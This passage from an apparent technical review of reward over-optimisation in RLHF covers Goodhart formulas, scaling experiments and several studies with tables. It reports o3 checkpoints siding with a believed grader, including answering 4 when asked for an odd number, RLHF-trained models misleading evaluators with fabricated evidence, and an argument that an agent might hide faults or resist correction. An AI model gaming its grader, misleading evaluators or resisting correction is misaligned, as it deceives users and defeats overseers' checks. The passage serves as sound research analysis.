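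A pretrained model has already read about rewards and graders, so its samples can include reasoning about them, which training can then reinforce. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues tested whether a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards (*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, 2026). They trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded one coding style, while another authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, preferred the opposite style. The other set reversed these preferences. The difference between the two copies' behaviour shows which authority the model follows.

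They applied the test to successive checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. Later checkpoints tended to side with the grader more, while their choices between other authorities changed little. In a separate example, a late checkpoint was asked for a random odd number, saw a stray note that a grader rewarded even ones, and answered 4.

This is some evidence that long training can produce the kind of behaviour Turner thought unlikely, though Højmark and colleagues do not distinguish models that value the grader's approval in itself from those that pursue it for another purpose. The documents described graders for tasks with checkable answers, so the evidence about learned reward models is indirect.

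### Whether optimisation needs a limit set in advance

In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that general-purpose AI needs a "principled limit" on optimisation, which could mean stopping training early or restricting the size of the model. They reason from general facts about machine learning. Training never satisfies its objective exactly, and the objective never captures exactly what the developer wants. Under strong enough optimisation, these gaps plausibly make the true reward fall. Nobody can predict where the fall will begin, and after that point a capable system may resist correction.

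Their first premise is true, but it supports their conclusion less than they suggest. They divide the shortfall into three errors: the network cannot represent the ideal solution, the data are finite, and the optimiser stops before reaching the best solution available. The last error keeps a system away from the proxy's maximum, so theorems about policies at that maximum apply less directly to it. The early stopping that Maier and colleagues recommend would deliberately increase this error. The premise also holds however small the errors are, so even a classifier that mislabels one image in a million fails to satisfy its objective in their sense.

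The claim that misspecification is unavoidable is also plausible for any learned reward model. Maier and colleagues add that even a single person rarely has a coherent utility function. This is a problem for their own argument, because they next compare the proxy with a true goal that assigns a number to every possible model. If no such goal exists, the size of the gap between the two is undefined, and so are the tails of its distribution.

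That next step is the weakest. Maier and colleagues say that the true reward keeps rising only if the error has a thinner tail than the true goal, and that this is unlikely because the error can grow along many dimensions that the proxy leaves open. But the number of dimensions does not determine how heavy a tail is, and the result also depends on how the error relates to the true reward. They report no measurements of tails. They also argue that harm is a plausible default because nobody can tell which case applies, but ignorance about the tails is equally compatible with the harmless cases. In a short summary of the paper, Maier and Maier state the conclusion more strongly, writing that pushing optimisation too far "likely leads to catastrophic Goodhart failures".

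Probably nobody can locate the breaking point before training. Karwowski and colleagues' rule would need a bound on the angle, and the tests of best-of-N need outputs whose true reward people already know. But Maier and colleagues infer this from the lack of a formula for the true goal, and people can notice that outputs have become worse without a formula. Suppose people compare 1,000 pairs of outputs, each with one from the current checkpoint and one from an earlier checkpoint. If the true rate of preference for the current outputs is 45%, the measured rate will be below 50% in more than 99.9% of such tests. The developer can then go back to the earlier checkpoint, so overshooting wastes some computing time but does no lasting harm.

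There are at least four situations in which this would not work:

- **Rare harm.** If one answer in 100,000 is disastrous, a sample of 1,000 answers has only a 1% chance of including one.
- **Shared blind spots.** If the evaluators fall for the same confident errors as the people who labelled the training data, their judgements will go on rising with the proxy.
- **Behaviour that depends on the grader.** In two tests by Højmark and colleagues, the honesty of a late o3 checkpoint depended heavily on whether it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. Such a model could pass an evaluation and behave differently elsewhere.
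- **Harm during training.** An agent that can act on outside systems while it trains may do damage before anyone compares checkpoints.

The last two are closest to what Maier and colleagues fear. They argue that almost any goal gives a capable agent reasons to preserve itself and avoid modification, so a system past the breaking point might hide the problem or prevent its own correction. The harm would then be irreversible, so waiting to detect it would be a mistake. But this argument depends on a separate assumption about agents, which they acknowledge some philosophers dispute, and it does not follow from the proxy theorems.

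The proposed limit is meant for cases where nobody can locate the breaking point, but then nobody can know that a limit fixed in advance lies below that point, or how much useful training the limit rules out. A cautious limit might still be justified where a mistake would be irreversible, just as engineers leave margins for loads they cannot predict. But engineers choose those margins using data about past failures, and for AI systems such data come from monitored training runs.

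### Which assumptions hold in practice

Two of the theorems' common assumptions hold in nearly all training on learned reward models. Three others hold only in some cases, and not every theorem needs all three.

| Assumption | Does it hold in real training? |
|---|---|
| The proxy is imperfect | Yes, for any learned reward model |
| The policy class is rich | Closely enough. A network cannot represent every possible policy, but small changes to its parameters can shift its behaviour in a vast number of ways |
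| The proxy stays fixed | Often within one run. Between runs, developers can collect new comparisons and retrain the reward model |
| Optimisation is unlimited | Never literally. Long runs and large searches come closer to it than short ones with a strong KL penalty |
| Nobody monitors the true reward | Sometimes. Developers can evaluate checkpoints, but they may miss rare or hidden harm |

The first two assumptions are enough for the unhackability theorem but not for predicting a harmful result. Whether the result is harmful also depends on how far training goes and what the developers do along the way, and they have some choice in both. A long run against a frozen reward model, with no human evaluation until the end, comes close to meeting all five assumptions, while a short run with frequent checks meets only the first two.

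## Experiments with a large model standing in for human judgement

Gao and colleagues optimised policies against frozen reward models to measure how far the true reward rises before it falls. Human ratings would have been too expensive because the effects are small and each curve needs many measurements, so the researchers used a large reward model's scores to judge the answers instead.

### The design

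The *gold reward model* had 6 billion parameters and came from the InstructGPT project. The team used it to score pairs of answers to the same prompt and always recorded the higher-scoring answer as preferred. They kept a tenth of the resulting 100,000 comparisons for testing and used the rest to train smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. Each small model is a proxy for the gold model, much as an ordinary reward model is a proxy for human judgement.

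They then optimised a policy against each proxy, using best-of-N or PPO, and scored the results with the gold model. The policy usually had 1.2 billion parameters. They shifted the scores so that the starting policy averaged 0, and scaled the gold scores to a variance of 1. They set the KL penalty to zero in nearly all the PPO runs.

As optimisation went on, the proxy score kept rising while the gold score rose and then fell. Two formulas fit the gold scores well. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, they are

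$$R_{\text{best-of-N}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $R$ is the gain in gold score over the starting policy. The gain rises faster with a larger $\alpha$ and starts to fall sooner with a larger $\beta$. Both depend on the proxy and the optimisation method.

### Where the peak lies

For best-of-N, the slope of the curve is $\alpha - 2\beta d$, so the gain peaks at

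$$d = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}$$

The gain peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, where it is $\alpha^2/4\beta$. (A caption in the paper mistakenly gives $\alpha/2\beta$ as the maximum score.) It falls back to zero at $d = \alpha/\beta$, which is twice the distance of the peak and therefore four times the KL divergence.

The table works this out for $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, values chosen for illustration.

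| Samples (N) | KL divergence | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 0.99 |
| 256 | 4.5 | 1.22 |
| 1,400 | 6.25 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 1.16 |
| 200 billion | 25 | 0 |

Increasing N from 1,400 samples to 60,000 is over-optimisation, but it reduces the gain by only 7%. A developer would have to draw more than 200 billion samples per prompt to do worse than the starting policy. With these numbers, best-of-N can fall short of its peak, but it stays above the starting policy at any feasible N.

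Reinforcement learning can go further. Its curve peaks where $\log d = \alpha/\beta - 1$, and the gain is gone when $d$ is $e$ (about 2.7) times as large. If $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$, the peak is at a KL of 20 and the gain is gone by a KL of 148. Gao and colleagues found that, without a penalty, KL grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so $d$ grows roughly in proportion to the steps. If the formula holds that far, a run that lasts 2.7 times as long as it takes to reach the peak ends with no gain, and a longer run leaves the model worse than it started. An inattentive developer could easily train for that long.

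The evidence for the best-of-N formula is unusually good. Gao and colleagues chose it after seeing data only up to N = 1,000, then ran the experiment up to N = 60,000 and found that the formula still fit. They also extrapolated the reinforcement learning formula from low KL to high KL, but they did not make this prediction before seeing the data. That formula must also be wrong near zero KL, where its slope becomes infinite.

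They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy scores, which rose roughly in proportion to $d$ and kept rising after the gold score peaked. A developer who watches only the proxy therefore gets no warning. But a few measurements of the true reward at low KL might be enough to predict the peak. In the example above, gains of 0.99 at N = 16 and 1.22 at N = 256 determine both coefficients and put the peak at 1,400 samples. If the second measurement were too high by 0.05, the predicted peak would move to about 7,900 samples, but the curve is so flat near its top that using that many would lose less than 2% of the available gain.

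Gao and colleagues attribute the shortfall of $\alpha$ below the slope of the proxy score to the regressional Goodhart effect. Under their assumptions about the noise, this effect cannot by itself make the gold score fall, so they attribute most of the $\beta$ term to the extremal Goodhart effect, which arises as the policy leaves the range of answers the proxy learned from. They add that the $\beta$ term implies an unlimited loss as optimisation continues indefinitely. The formula does imply this, but they fitted it to a limited range of KL, so it is not evidence about what happens far outside that range.

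### What changes the curve

Larger proxies did better. With 90,000 training comparisons and a fixed policy, both best-of-N coefficients changed smoothly with the number of parameters in the proxy. For reinforcement learning, a single value of $\alpha$ fit every size and only $\beta$ changed. Even a small change in $\beta$ can move the peak far, because $\beta$ appears in the exponent of the peak's position. In the example, reducing $\beta$ from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak from a KL of 20 to 106 and raises the maximum gain from 1.8 to 3.1.

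Training on more comparisons also helped, but less regularly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Repeating the same comparisons helped much less than adding new ones. Random guessing gives a loss of 0.693. The average loss was 0.686 after one pass over 2,000 comparisons, 0.684 after four passes, and 0.655 after one pass over 8,000 different comparisons. There was weak evidence that proxies with the same loss on held-out comparisons withstand optimisation equally well, whether size or data produced that loss.

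The size of the policy made little difference. A policy with 6 billion parameters started out better and gained less than the one with 1.2 billion, but both peaked at almost the same KL, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. With only two sizes compared, this is weak evidence on whether more capable systems exploit their proxies more.

The most surprising result is that, for a given KL divergence, the KL penalty raised the proxy score but not the gold score. All runs followed the same curve of gold score against KL, and a stronger penalty only made them stop earlier on it. A penalty can still prevent the gold score from falling by stopping the policy before the peak, but in these runs ending training early could have achieved the same. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may be particularly sensitive to their settings. PPO also limits how far each update can move the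 policy from its recent versions, which restrained the policy even when the explicit penalty was zero.

The peak gold score depends on the training method as well as the proxy. In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) trained policies by several methods on a matched benchmark and compared their best gold scores on held-out prompts. PPO reached 1.20, and GRPO, a related method that scores each answer relative to others for the same prompt, reached 1.27. A method that optimizes for the worst plausible reward model reached only 0.79, which suggests that too much caution can do more harm than good. Their own method, which minimizes the largest plausible shortfall from the best policy instead of maximizing the lowest plausible reward, reached 1.43.

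### Training on preferences directly

Some developers skip the separate reward model. The best-known method for this is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses the formula for the ideal KL-penalised policy in reverse. With $\beta$ again as the strength of the penalty, any policy $\pi$ is ideal for the reward

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

plus a constant for each prompt. Putting this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula gives a loss that depends only on the policy and the comparisons, so developers can train the policy on the comparisons directly. The proxy has not gone away, since the policy now contains an implicit reward model.

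Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested whether such training also leads to overoptimisation. They trained language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summarisation data, using DPO and two variants, IPO and SLiC, each at seven penalty strengths. They measured quality as the share of the resulting summaries that GPT-4 preferred to the ones in the dataset.

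Quality rose and then fell as the policy moved further from the reference. With a weak penalty, most runs peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data and declined over the rest of it. The smallest model deteriorated almost immediately, while the largest was more robust and showed little or no over-optimisation with IPO.

Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fit these results, with GPT-4's preferences in place of gold scores. Its error was half that of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. However, a quadratic curve in $d$, which has the same form as the best-of-N formula, fit about as well. The rise and fall is therefore better established than the exact shape of the curve.

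The cause may differ from the one in ordinary RLHF, where the policy produces new answers during training and learns to give ones that the reward model overrates. DPO in this form uses a fixed set of comparisons and never produces an answer to be scored. Rafailov and colleagues blame the loss function, which leaves the probabilities of most answers undetermined. Suppose that a prompt has three possible answers and the data contain two comparisons, both between the first two answers, with one person preferring each. If the reference policy gives these two answers equal probability, the loss is lowest for any policy that does the same. Such a policy could give each of them 50%, or it could give each 0.5% and put 99% on the third answer, which nobody has judged.

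They also trained a small network on an artificial task with a single comparison. All three methods moved substantial probability to sequences that were not in the data. This supports the second step of the argument for failure (that a high-scoring harmful policy exists) in a new form, because the loss does not penalize such a policy. It also gives some support to the third step, because training moved the network toward such a policy, though the task was far simpler than writing summaries.

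The accuracy of the implicit reward model on the comparisons had little or no relation to the quality of the summaries after controlling for model size, which makes over-optimisation hard to detect from the training statistics. These methods tend to exploit people's preference for longer answers, but policies trained with a length correction still over-optimised.

### How much more data helps

Neither study produced a formula for the effect of the number of comparisons. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one, which they derive from a simple model and then test.

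In the model, every possible response has a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. A prompt makes each response admissible with probability $p$. The developer has $M$ comparisons between pairs of responses, chosen without knowing the rewards or which prompt will come up. The reference policy knows nothing about the rewards. An informed policy can use all the comparisons, but its KL divergence from the reference policy cannot exceed $K$. Its average gain in true reward is then at most

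$$\sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

The proof treats the two limits separately. To see why $K$ limits the gain, take any positive number $t$. A standard inequality implies that a policy within $K$ nats of the reference can raise the average of $t$ times the reward by at most $K + t^2\sigma^2/2$, where the second term comes from the normal distribution. Dividing by $t$ gives

$$\text{gain} \le \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

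This holds for every $t$, and the tightest bound, at $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, is $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. It is fairly tight for best-of-N. At N = 8,192, where $K$ is about 8, the maximum gain under the bound is $4.0\sigma$, and a perfect proxy would achieve about $3.8\sigma$.

The data limits what the policy can gain because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different responses. The developer knows nothing about any other response, so choosing one gains nothing on average. Of the compared responses, at most $2pM$ on average are admissible for the prompt. The policy can do no better than pick the best of these, and the best of that many normal draws is on average at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1+2pM)}$ above the mean.

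The limit on the gain grows very slowly with the number of comparisons, because it depends on the square root of a logarithm. If $p = 1$ and $K$ is large enough not to matter, the limit is $3.8\sigma$ with 600 comparisons and $5.2\sigma$ with 300,000, an increase of only 37% for five hundred times as much data.

Aouad and colleagues also show that a well-designed dataset comes within a constant factor of the ceiling. The dataset compares every pair among about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses, which ranks them all. With 300,000 comparisons, this ranks 774 responses, and the best of them is about $3.2\sigma$ above average. As $M$ and $K$ grow, the ceiling is at most about $\sqrt{2}$ times what this dataset achieves. Random errors in the labels change the constant but not the form of the result.

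From this they conclude that the KL budget should grow like $\log(pM)$, since a smaller budget wastes data and a larger one risks over-optimisation. The theory supports the first reason but not the second. In their construction, the proxy scores each response at its average true reward given the comparisons, so the expected proxy score equals the expected true reward for every policy. Optimising the proxy harder therefore cannot lower the expected true reward, and the predicted gain levels off instead of falling. It can fall only if the proxy's scores differ from those averages, as a real neural network's do.

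### Testing the formula

The gold model was Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward, a reward model with 70 billion parameters. The proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters and came from a different model family, Qwen3. Aouad and colleagues took 1,000 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations, drew 600 responses to each from a fixed policy, and paired them to make 300 comparisons per prompt. The datasets ranged from 600 to 300,000 comparisons.

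They tested each proxy on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each. For each number of comparisons, they recorded the highest average gold score that best-of-N reached at any N up to 8,192. They also tried *tilting*, which gives each response a weight proportional to the exponential of its proxy score. This imitates the ideal KL-penalised policy without training one.

They then fitted curves of the form $a + b f(M)$ to the peaks, with four choices of $f$. The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation in the peaks that each curve accounts for, in four of their ten settings.

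| Proxy size | Labels | Method | √log M | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | Exact | Best-of-N | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6 billion | Noisy | Best-of-N | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7 billion | Noisy | Best-of-N | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4 billion | Exact | Tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The data clearly rule out growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$, but they hardly distinguish $\sqrt{\log M}$ from $\log M$. For the smallest proxy, $\log M$ fits slightly better under both methods when the labels are noisy, and the difference is not statistically significant when they are exact. For the two larger proxies with exact labels, $\sqrt{\log M}$ fits significantly better.

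Predictably, the two curves fit almost equally well over this range. If they agree at 600 comparisons and at 300,000, they differ in between by at most about 4% of the total rise. Telling them apart would take very precise measurements or a much wider range of $M$. The choice hardly matters to a developer, since both curves imply that each additional comparison is worth much less than the one before.

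The theory itself is harder to confirm from these fits because $a$ and $b$ are free, so the fits test the shape of the curve but not its height. The value of $p$ is also unknown. At N = 8,192 the KL divergence is about 8 nats, so with $p = 1$ the ceiling would stop rising at about 1,500 comparisons, but the peaks kept rising well beyond that. This is consistent with the theory if $p$ is below about 0.005 or if the actual gains are well below the ceiling, but the experiment cannot distinguish these explanations.

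A more basic mismatch is that the theorem counts only a policy's information about responses that appear in the comparisons, while the test prompts were new and the proxies had not been trained on any comparisons of responses to them. Taken literally, the model predicts no gain on such prompts, but the proxies did gain, because they generalised. Aouad and colleagues describe $p$ as a stylised measure of how well preference data carry over between prompts, so the theory is more an analogy for the experiment than an explanation of it. They also found that the gold scores for four prompts were not normally distributed.

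The experiment also increased the number of prompts and training updates along with the number of comparisons. The prompts rose from two to 1,000. The proxies made one pass through the data in batches of 600 comparisons, so the smallest dataset allowed one update and the largest allowed 500. Gao and colleagues found that repeated passes over the same data barely helped, which makes it less likely that the number of updates explains the result. But they tested this with thousands of comparisons, not with a dataset so small that one pass gave a single update.

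Aouad and colleagues found each peak by looking at the gold scores. A developer without a gold model would not know which N to choose and would normally score below the peak. The paper lists tests with human preferences and with actual policy training as future work. Tilting and best-of-N only choose among responses the reference policy already produces, so neither can find the extremely unlikely outputs that a long reinforcement learning run might reach.

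### The gold model's own mistakes

All of these experiments replace the true reward with another model's opinion, and that model makes mistakes too. Gao and colleagues print the answers that best-of-N chose for a riddle: "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten samples the winner was "A sponge", which is correct, and the gold model scored it at 0.48. With 100 samples it was a confused description of a tornado, at −0.34. With 30,000 samples it was a definition of a pothole, and the gold model scored that at 0.55. By the gold standard, then, optimisation ended in a success, while a person would say that it had found the right answer at ten samples and lost it again. (The smooth curves are averages over many prompts, and individual prompts are often this erratic.)

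Larger and newer gold models are still fallible. RM-Bench and JudgeBench test whether a model can identify the better of two answers, so guessing would score 50%. The gold model that Aouad and colleagues used scores 79.9% on RM-Bench and 73.7% on JudgeBench, according to the hosting company Featherless' page *Llama 3.3 Nemotron 70B Reward* (2025). These were strong results at the time. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) reports that reward models trained on its dataset of more than 40,000 human-annotated samples scored 82.4% and 73.7%, about ten percentage points above the best earlier reward models.

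Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work. An ordinary reward model can depart from its labels, and the labels can depart from what people want, but their experiment measures only the first gap. They also point out that reward models tend to resemble each other. The gold model and all the proxies were versions of GPT-3, so they probably shared some errors. An answer that exploits a shared error raises both scores and looks like an improvement, so the design may understate over-optimisation relative to human judgement. The proxies in the 2026 experiment came from a different model family than the gold model, which probably reduces this problem but does not remove it.

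The design may exaggerate the danger in other respects. Gao and colleagues optimised against proxies as small as 3 million parameters, a two-thousandth of the size of the gold model, without a penalty or fresh data. A developer would use a larger reward model and could collect new comparisons during training.

Models also judge more consistently than people do, as *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) notes. It used the same design because human evaluation was unaffordable. Aouad and colleagues tried to allow for this inconsistency in human labels by choosing labels at random according to the Bradley–Terry formula, which changed 33.6% of them. The peaks still rose with the amount of data in much the same way. But random mistakes tend to cancel out as comparisons accumulate, unlike a bias that many labellers share.

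Researchers can check a gold model against another judge. *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024) counts a policy as having hacked the gold model if its gold score improves while its GPT-4 rating gets worse. This catches flaws that only one judge has, but not those that both share.

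## Experiments checked against people and measured outcomes

Stiennon and colleagues measured over-optimisation with human judges in 2020, two years before Gao and colleagues measured it with a model as the judge. They trained several policies against an early reward model with 1.3 billion parameters, varying the KL penalty to change the strength of optimisation, and asked labellers to compare the policies' summaries with human-written ones. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but stronger optimisation made them worse while the reward model still gave them high scores. Eventually those scores correlated negatively with the labellers' preferences.

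The same procedure produced good and bad summaries, depending on how far the team let the policy move from its reference policy. The most extreme policy whose summaries the team printed had moved 250 nats. The two policies behind the main results had moved only 18 and 14 nats, and these were clear improvements. Labellers preferred the smaller policy's summaries to the human-written ones in 61% of comparisons, against 43% for a model ten times its size that had only imitated human summaries. The larger policy won about 65% of comparisons even after a correction for its longer summaries.

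The team also corrected the reward model along the way. The data for the final version included more than 8,000 comparisons between summaries from policies optimised against the early version. The larger final reward model still agreed with labellers less often on pairs from the optimised policy (62.3%) than on pairs from the imitation model (69.7%). But labellers' agreement with each other also fell, from about 71% to 60%, so the reward model remained roughly as reliable as another labeller.

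An experiment using best-of-N sampling with up to 2,048 samples compared learned reward models with ROUGE, a coded proxy that counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written one. Summary quality peaked sooner, and at a much lower level, under ROUGE than under any of the learned reward models.

### When human approval is the failing proxy

If people want correct summaries or answers, labellers' preferences are themselves a proxy. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured approval separately from correctness in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* by using tasks with known answers. In one task, a 7-billion-parameter language model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, a model of the same size wrote a program, which counted as correct if it passed all of the problem's unit tests (34 on average).

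They trained the question-answering model with PPO against two learned reward models. One had learned from people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two chatbots. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they used a scorer that checked only the two easiest unit tests. It was meant to imitate evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. Its verdicts correlated with evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, almost as well as evaluators' verdicts correlated with each other (0.63) and better than the programs' actual correctness did (0.49).

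Thirty-five evaluators then had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. They judged outputs from before and after training, for 250 questions per task, without knowing which model had produced them. Correctness barely changed after training, but the evaluators approved more outputs and made more mistakes. In the table, a false positive is a wrong output that an evaluator accepts.

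| Reward used in training | Change in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model of judged arguments | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Model of Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Two unit tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

In the first row, evaluators ended up doing worse than a coin flip. Persuasive wrong answers explain only part of this. If correctness stayed the same, the changes in approval and error imply that, per 100 answers, evaluators accepted about 11 more wrong ones and rejected about five more correct ones. In the other two rows, nearly all the additional errors were wrong outputs that evaluators accepted.

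Evaluators described how the trained models misled them. The models' fabricated evidence became more plausible, and their arguments for wrong answers no longer contained contradictions. Their programs became harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests. One program from a trained model passed every test an evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full test set.

Training caused no actual loss if the true reward measures only correctness, but it did if the true reward also includes what people believe after reading an answer. A developer who used these evaluators to compare checkpoints would have kept the trained model and recorded an improvement, because the evaluators missed the same errors as the reward model.

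When Wen and colleagues trained models directly on correctness, correctness rose and false positives increased much less, which suggests that the flawed rewards caused most of the effect. However, the programming result is evidence about programmatic scorers, and the question-answering result may depend on an unusual setup. The paper's overview of its training data lists only the question and the two answers as the model's input, although in one example the model quotes from the passage. A model that could not read the passage would have had few ways to raise its score other than arguing better. Evaluators also had only three minutes for a passage of about 5,000 tokens, and might have caught more errors with more time.

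### Forecasting the gain from gentle optimisation

A developer with reliable human ratings can predict the start of the curve before training. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, call their method PACE. It starts from a fixed set of outputs, each with a proxy score $r$ and an average human rating $J$. Optimisation multiplies the probability of each output by $e^{tr}$, as the ideal KL-penalised policy does with $t = 1/\beta$. For small amounts of optimisation, the gain in human rating is approximately

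$$A\sqrt{d} + Bd$$

Here $d$ is the KL divergence itself, whereas in Gao and colleagues' formulas it was the square root.

The first term follows from two approximations. For small $t$, the average human rating rises by about $t\,\mathrm{Cov}(J, r)$, because outputs gain probability in proportion to how far their proxy score is above average. The KL divergence grows more slowly, as $t^2\sigma_r^2/2$, where $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation of the proxy scores. Solving this for $t$ and substituting gives

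$$A = \frac{\sqrt{2}\,\mathrm{Cov}(J, r)}{\sigma_r}$$

$A$ therefore depends on how strongly human ratings rise with the proxy across all outputs. The second coefficient depends on whether the relationship holds among the high scores, where optimisation is moving the probability. With $\bar J$ and $\bar r$ for deviations from the averages, it is

$$B = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\bar J\,\bar r^2]}{\sigma_r^2} - \frac{2\,\mathrm{Cov}(J,r)\,\mathbb{E}[\bar r^3]}{3\sigma_r^4}$$

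The second fraction is a correction for lopsided proxy scores and is zero if they are symmetric.

Suppose three equally likely summaries have proxy scores of −1, 0 and 1. If people rate them 0, 1 and 2, then $A$ is 1.15 and $B$ is zero. If people rate them 0, 2 and 2, $A$ is the same but $B$ is −0.33, because people rate the summary with the highest proxy score no higher than the middle one. In the second case, at $d = 0.10$, the predicted gain is 0.365 using the first term alone and 0.332 using both terms. The actual gain is 0.327.

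Choi and colleagues tested the forecast on public collections of summaries, translations and stories that several people had rated. They used one person's ratings as the proxy and the average of the other people's ratings as the true reward. In a fourth test, they used the language model GPT-4o's scores for the summaries as the proxy. In each test, they estimated $A$ and $B$ from 30% of the outputs and predicted the gain on the remaining 70%. The table gives the results at $d = 0.10$. The units differ between rows because each collection has its own rating scale.

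| Collection and proxy | Average actual gain | Error with A and B | Error with A alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, one rater | 0.2147 | 0.0174 | 0.0310 |
| Translations, one rater | 0.8524 | 0.0846 | 0.1298 |
| Stories, one rater | 0.3327 | 0.0148 | 0.0162 |
| Summaries, GPT-4o | 0.0680 | 0.0118 | 0.0165 |

With both terms, the errors are 4% to 17% of the gain. Adding $B$ also reduced the error when learned reward models were used as proxies for the summaries. A forecast based only on how consistent the ratings were did much worse, and for GPT-4o it was worse than predicting no gain. More flexible curve-fitting methods did about as well as PACE, so the formula's main advantage is that a developer can see where the forecast comes from. A few extreme scores can also distort the estimates of $B$. When Choi and colleagues gave 1% of the stories extremely high proxy scores, the new estimates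 had no useful relation to the original ones.

These tests only reweighted existing texts and did not train a model. In a further experiment, Choi and colleagues used DPO to train a language model with 3 billion parameters on preferences from one reward model, and scored the results with a second reward model instead of people. To measure the gain, they reweighted 32 fixed answers per prompt according to how much more or less likely training had made each one. The gain was 0.021, about half of the 0.042 that ideal reweighting would have achieved at the same KL divergence. The PACE forecast was off by 0.017 on average, only slightly better than forecasting zero. Real training evidently changes much besides the proxy score, and some of the KL divergence comes from changes that do not improve the answers.

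The forecast also covers only very gentle optimisation. Choi and colleagues checked it up to $d = 0.10$, but best-of-N with two samples reaches about 0.19. A negative $B$ means the gain is levelling off, and it does not predict a later fall. A good forecast at small $d$ does not rule out disaster under stronger optimisation. In the drain example, one reward model's only error is to score the dangerous answer at 4. The law forecasts a gain of 0.56 for this model at $d = 0.10$, and the actual gain is 0.55, although maximising its score is disastrous.

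### More successes and more wrong drawers

An average can also hide a growing fault. In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The reward came from Robometer, a learned model that scores a robot's behaviour from camera images and a written instruction. The simulator recorded the actual position of every drawer, so the researchers could measure the outcome exactly. They paid particular attention to failures in which the robot opened the upper drawer instead.

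They ran the training five times with Robometer and five times with the simulator's own measure of task completion, and tested each resulting policy in 512 trials.

| Outcome | Before training | Trained on Robometer | Trained on task completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle drawer opened | 17.2% | 27.4% | 31.1% |
| Wrong drawer opened | 14.1% | 25.0% | 15.7% |
| Other failure | 68.7% | 47.6% | 53.2% |

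Robometer training raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points and the rate of opening the wrong drawer by 10.9 points. Both rates also rose with a second reward model. On a physical robot arm, with 120 trials per condition, Robometer training raised the success rate from 10.8% to 17.5% and the wrong-drawer rate from 8.3% to 24.2%. Policies trained on task completion opened the wrong drawer in 10.0% of trials.

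Whether the Robometer runs worked depends on how bad it is to open the wrong drawer. Suppose a success is worth 1, an ordinary failure 0 and a wrong drawer $-c$. Training on Robometer then changes the true reward by $0.102 - 0.109c$, which is positive as long as $c$ is below about 0.94. So the robot improved if a wrong drawer is only a nuisance, but training caused an actual loss if the upper drawer holds something dangerous, even though the success rate rose by more than half. There is an ideal loss whatever the value of $c$, because training on task completion produced more successes and fewer wrong drawers.

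A developer's usual checks would have missed this because Robometer's overall accuracy looked good. It scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time, but most failures achieved little and were easy to recognise. When the failure involved the wrong drawer, Robometer scored the success higher only 54% of the time, barely better than chance.

The success rate would not have revealed the problem either, because the new wrong-drawer outcomes mostly did not replace successes. In further runs from a different starting policy, training turned 302 ordinary failures into successes and another 189 into wrong-drawer outcomes.

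### Which faults grow

The general condition for such growth comes from work on sycophancy, a language model's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, start from the ideal KL-penalised policy. Let $g$ be 1 for outputs with some fault and 0 for all others. Training then changes the frequency of the fault by

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}\big(g,\ e^{r/\beta}\big)}{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]}$$

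with both quantities calculated under the reference policy. When the penalty is strong, so that optimisation is weak, the fault becomes more common if outputs with it score higher *on average* than outputs without it. They do not have to score higher than good outputs.

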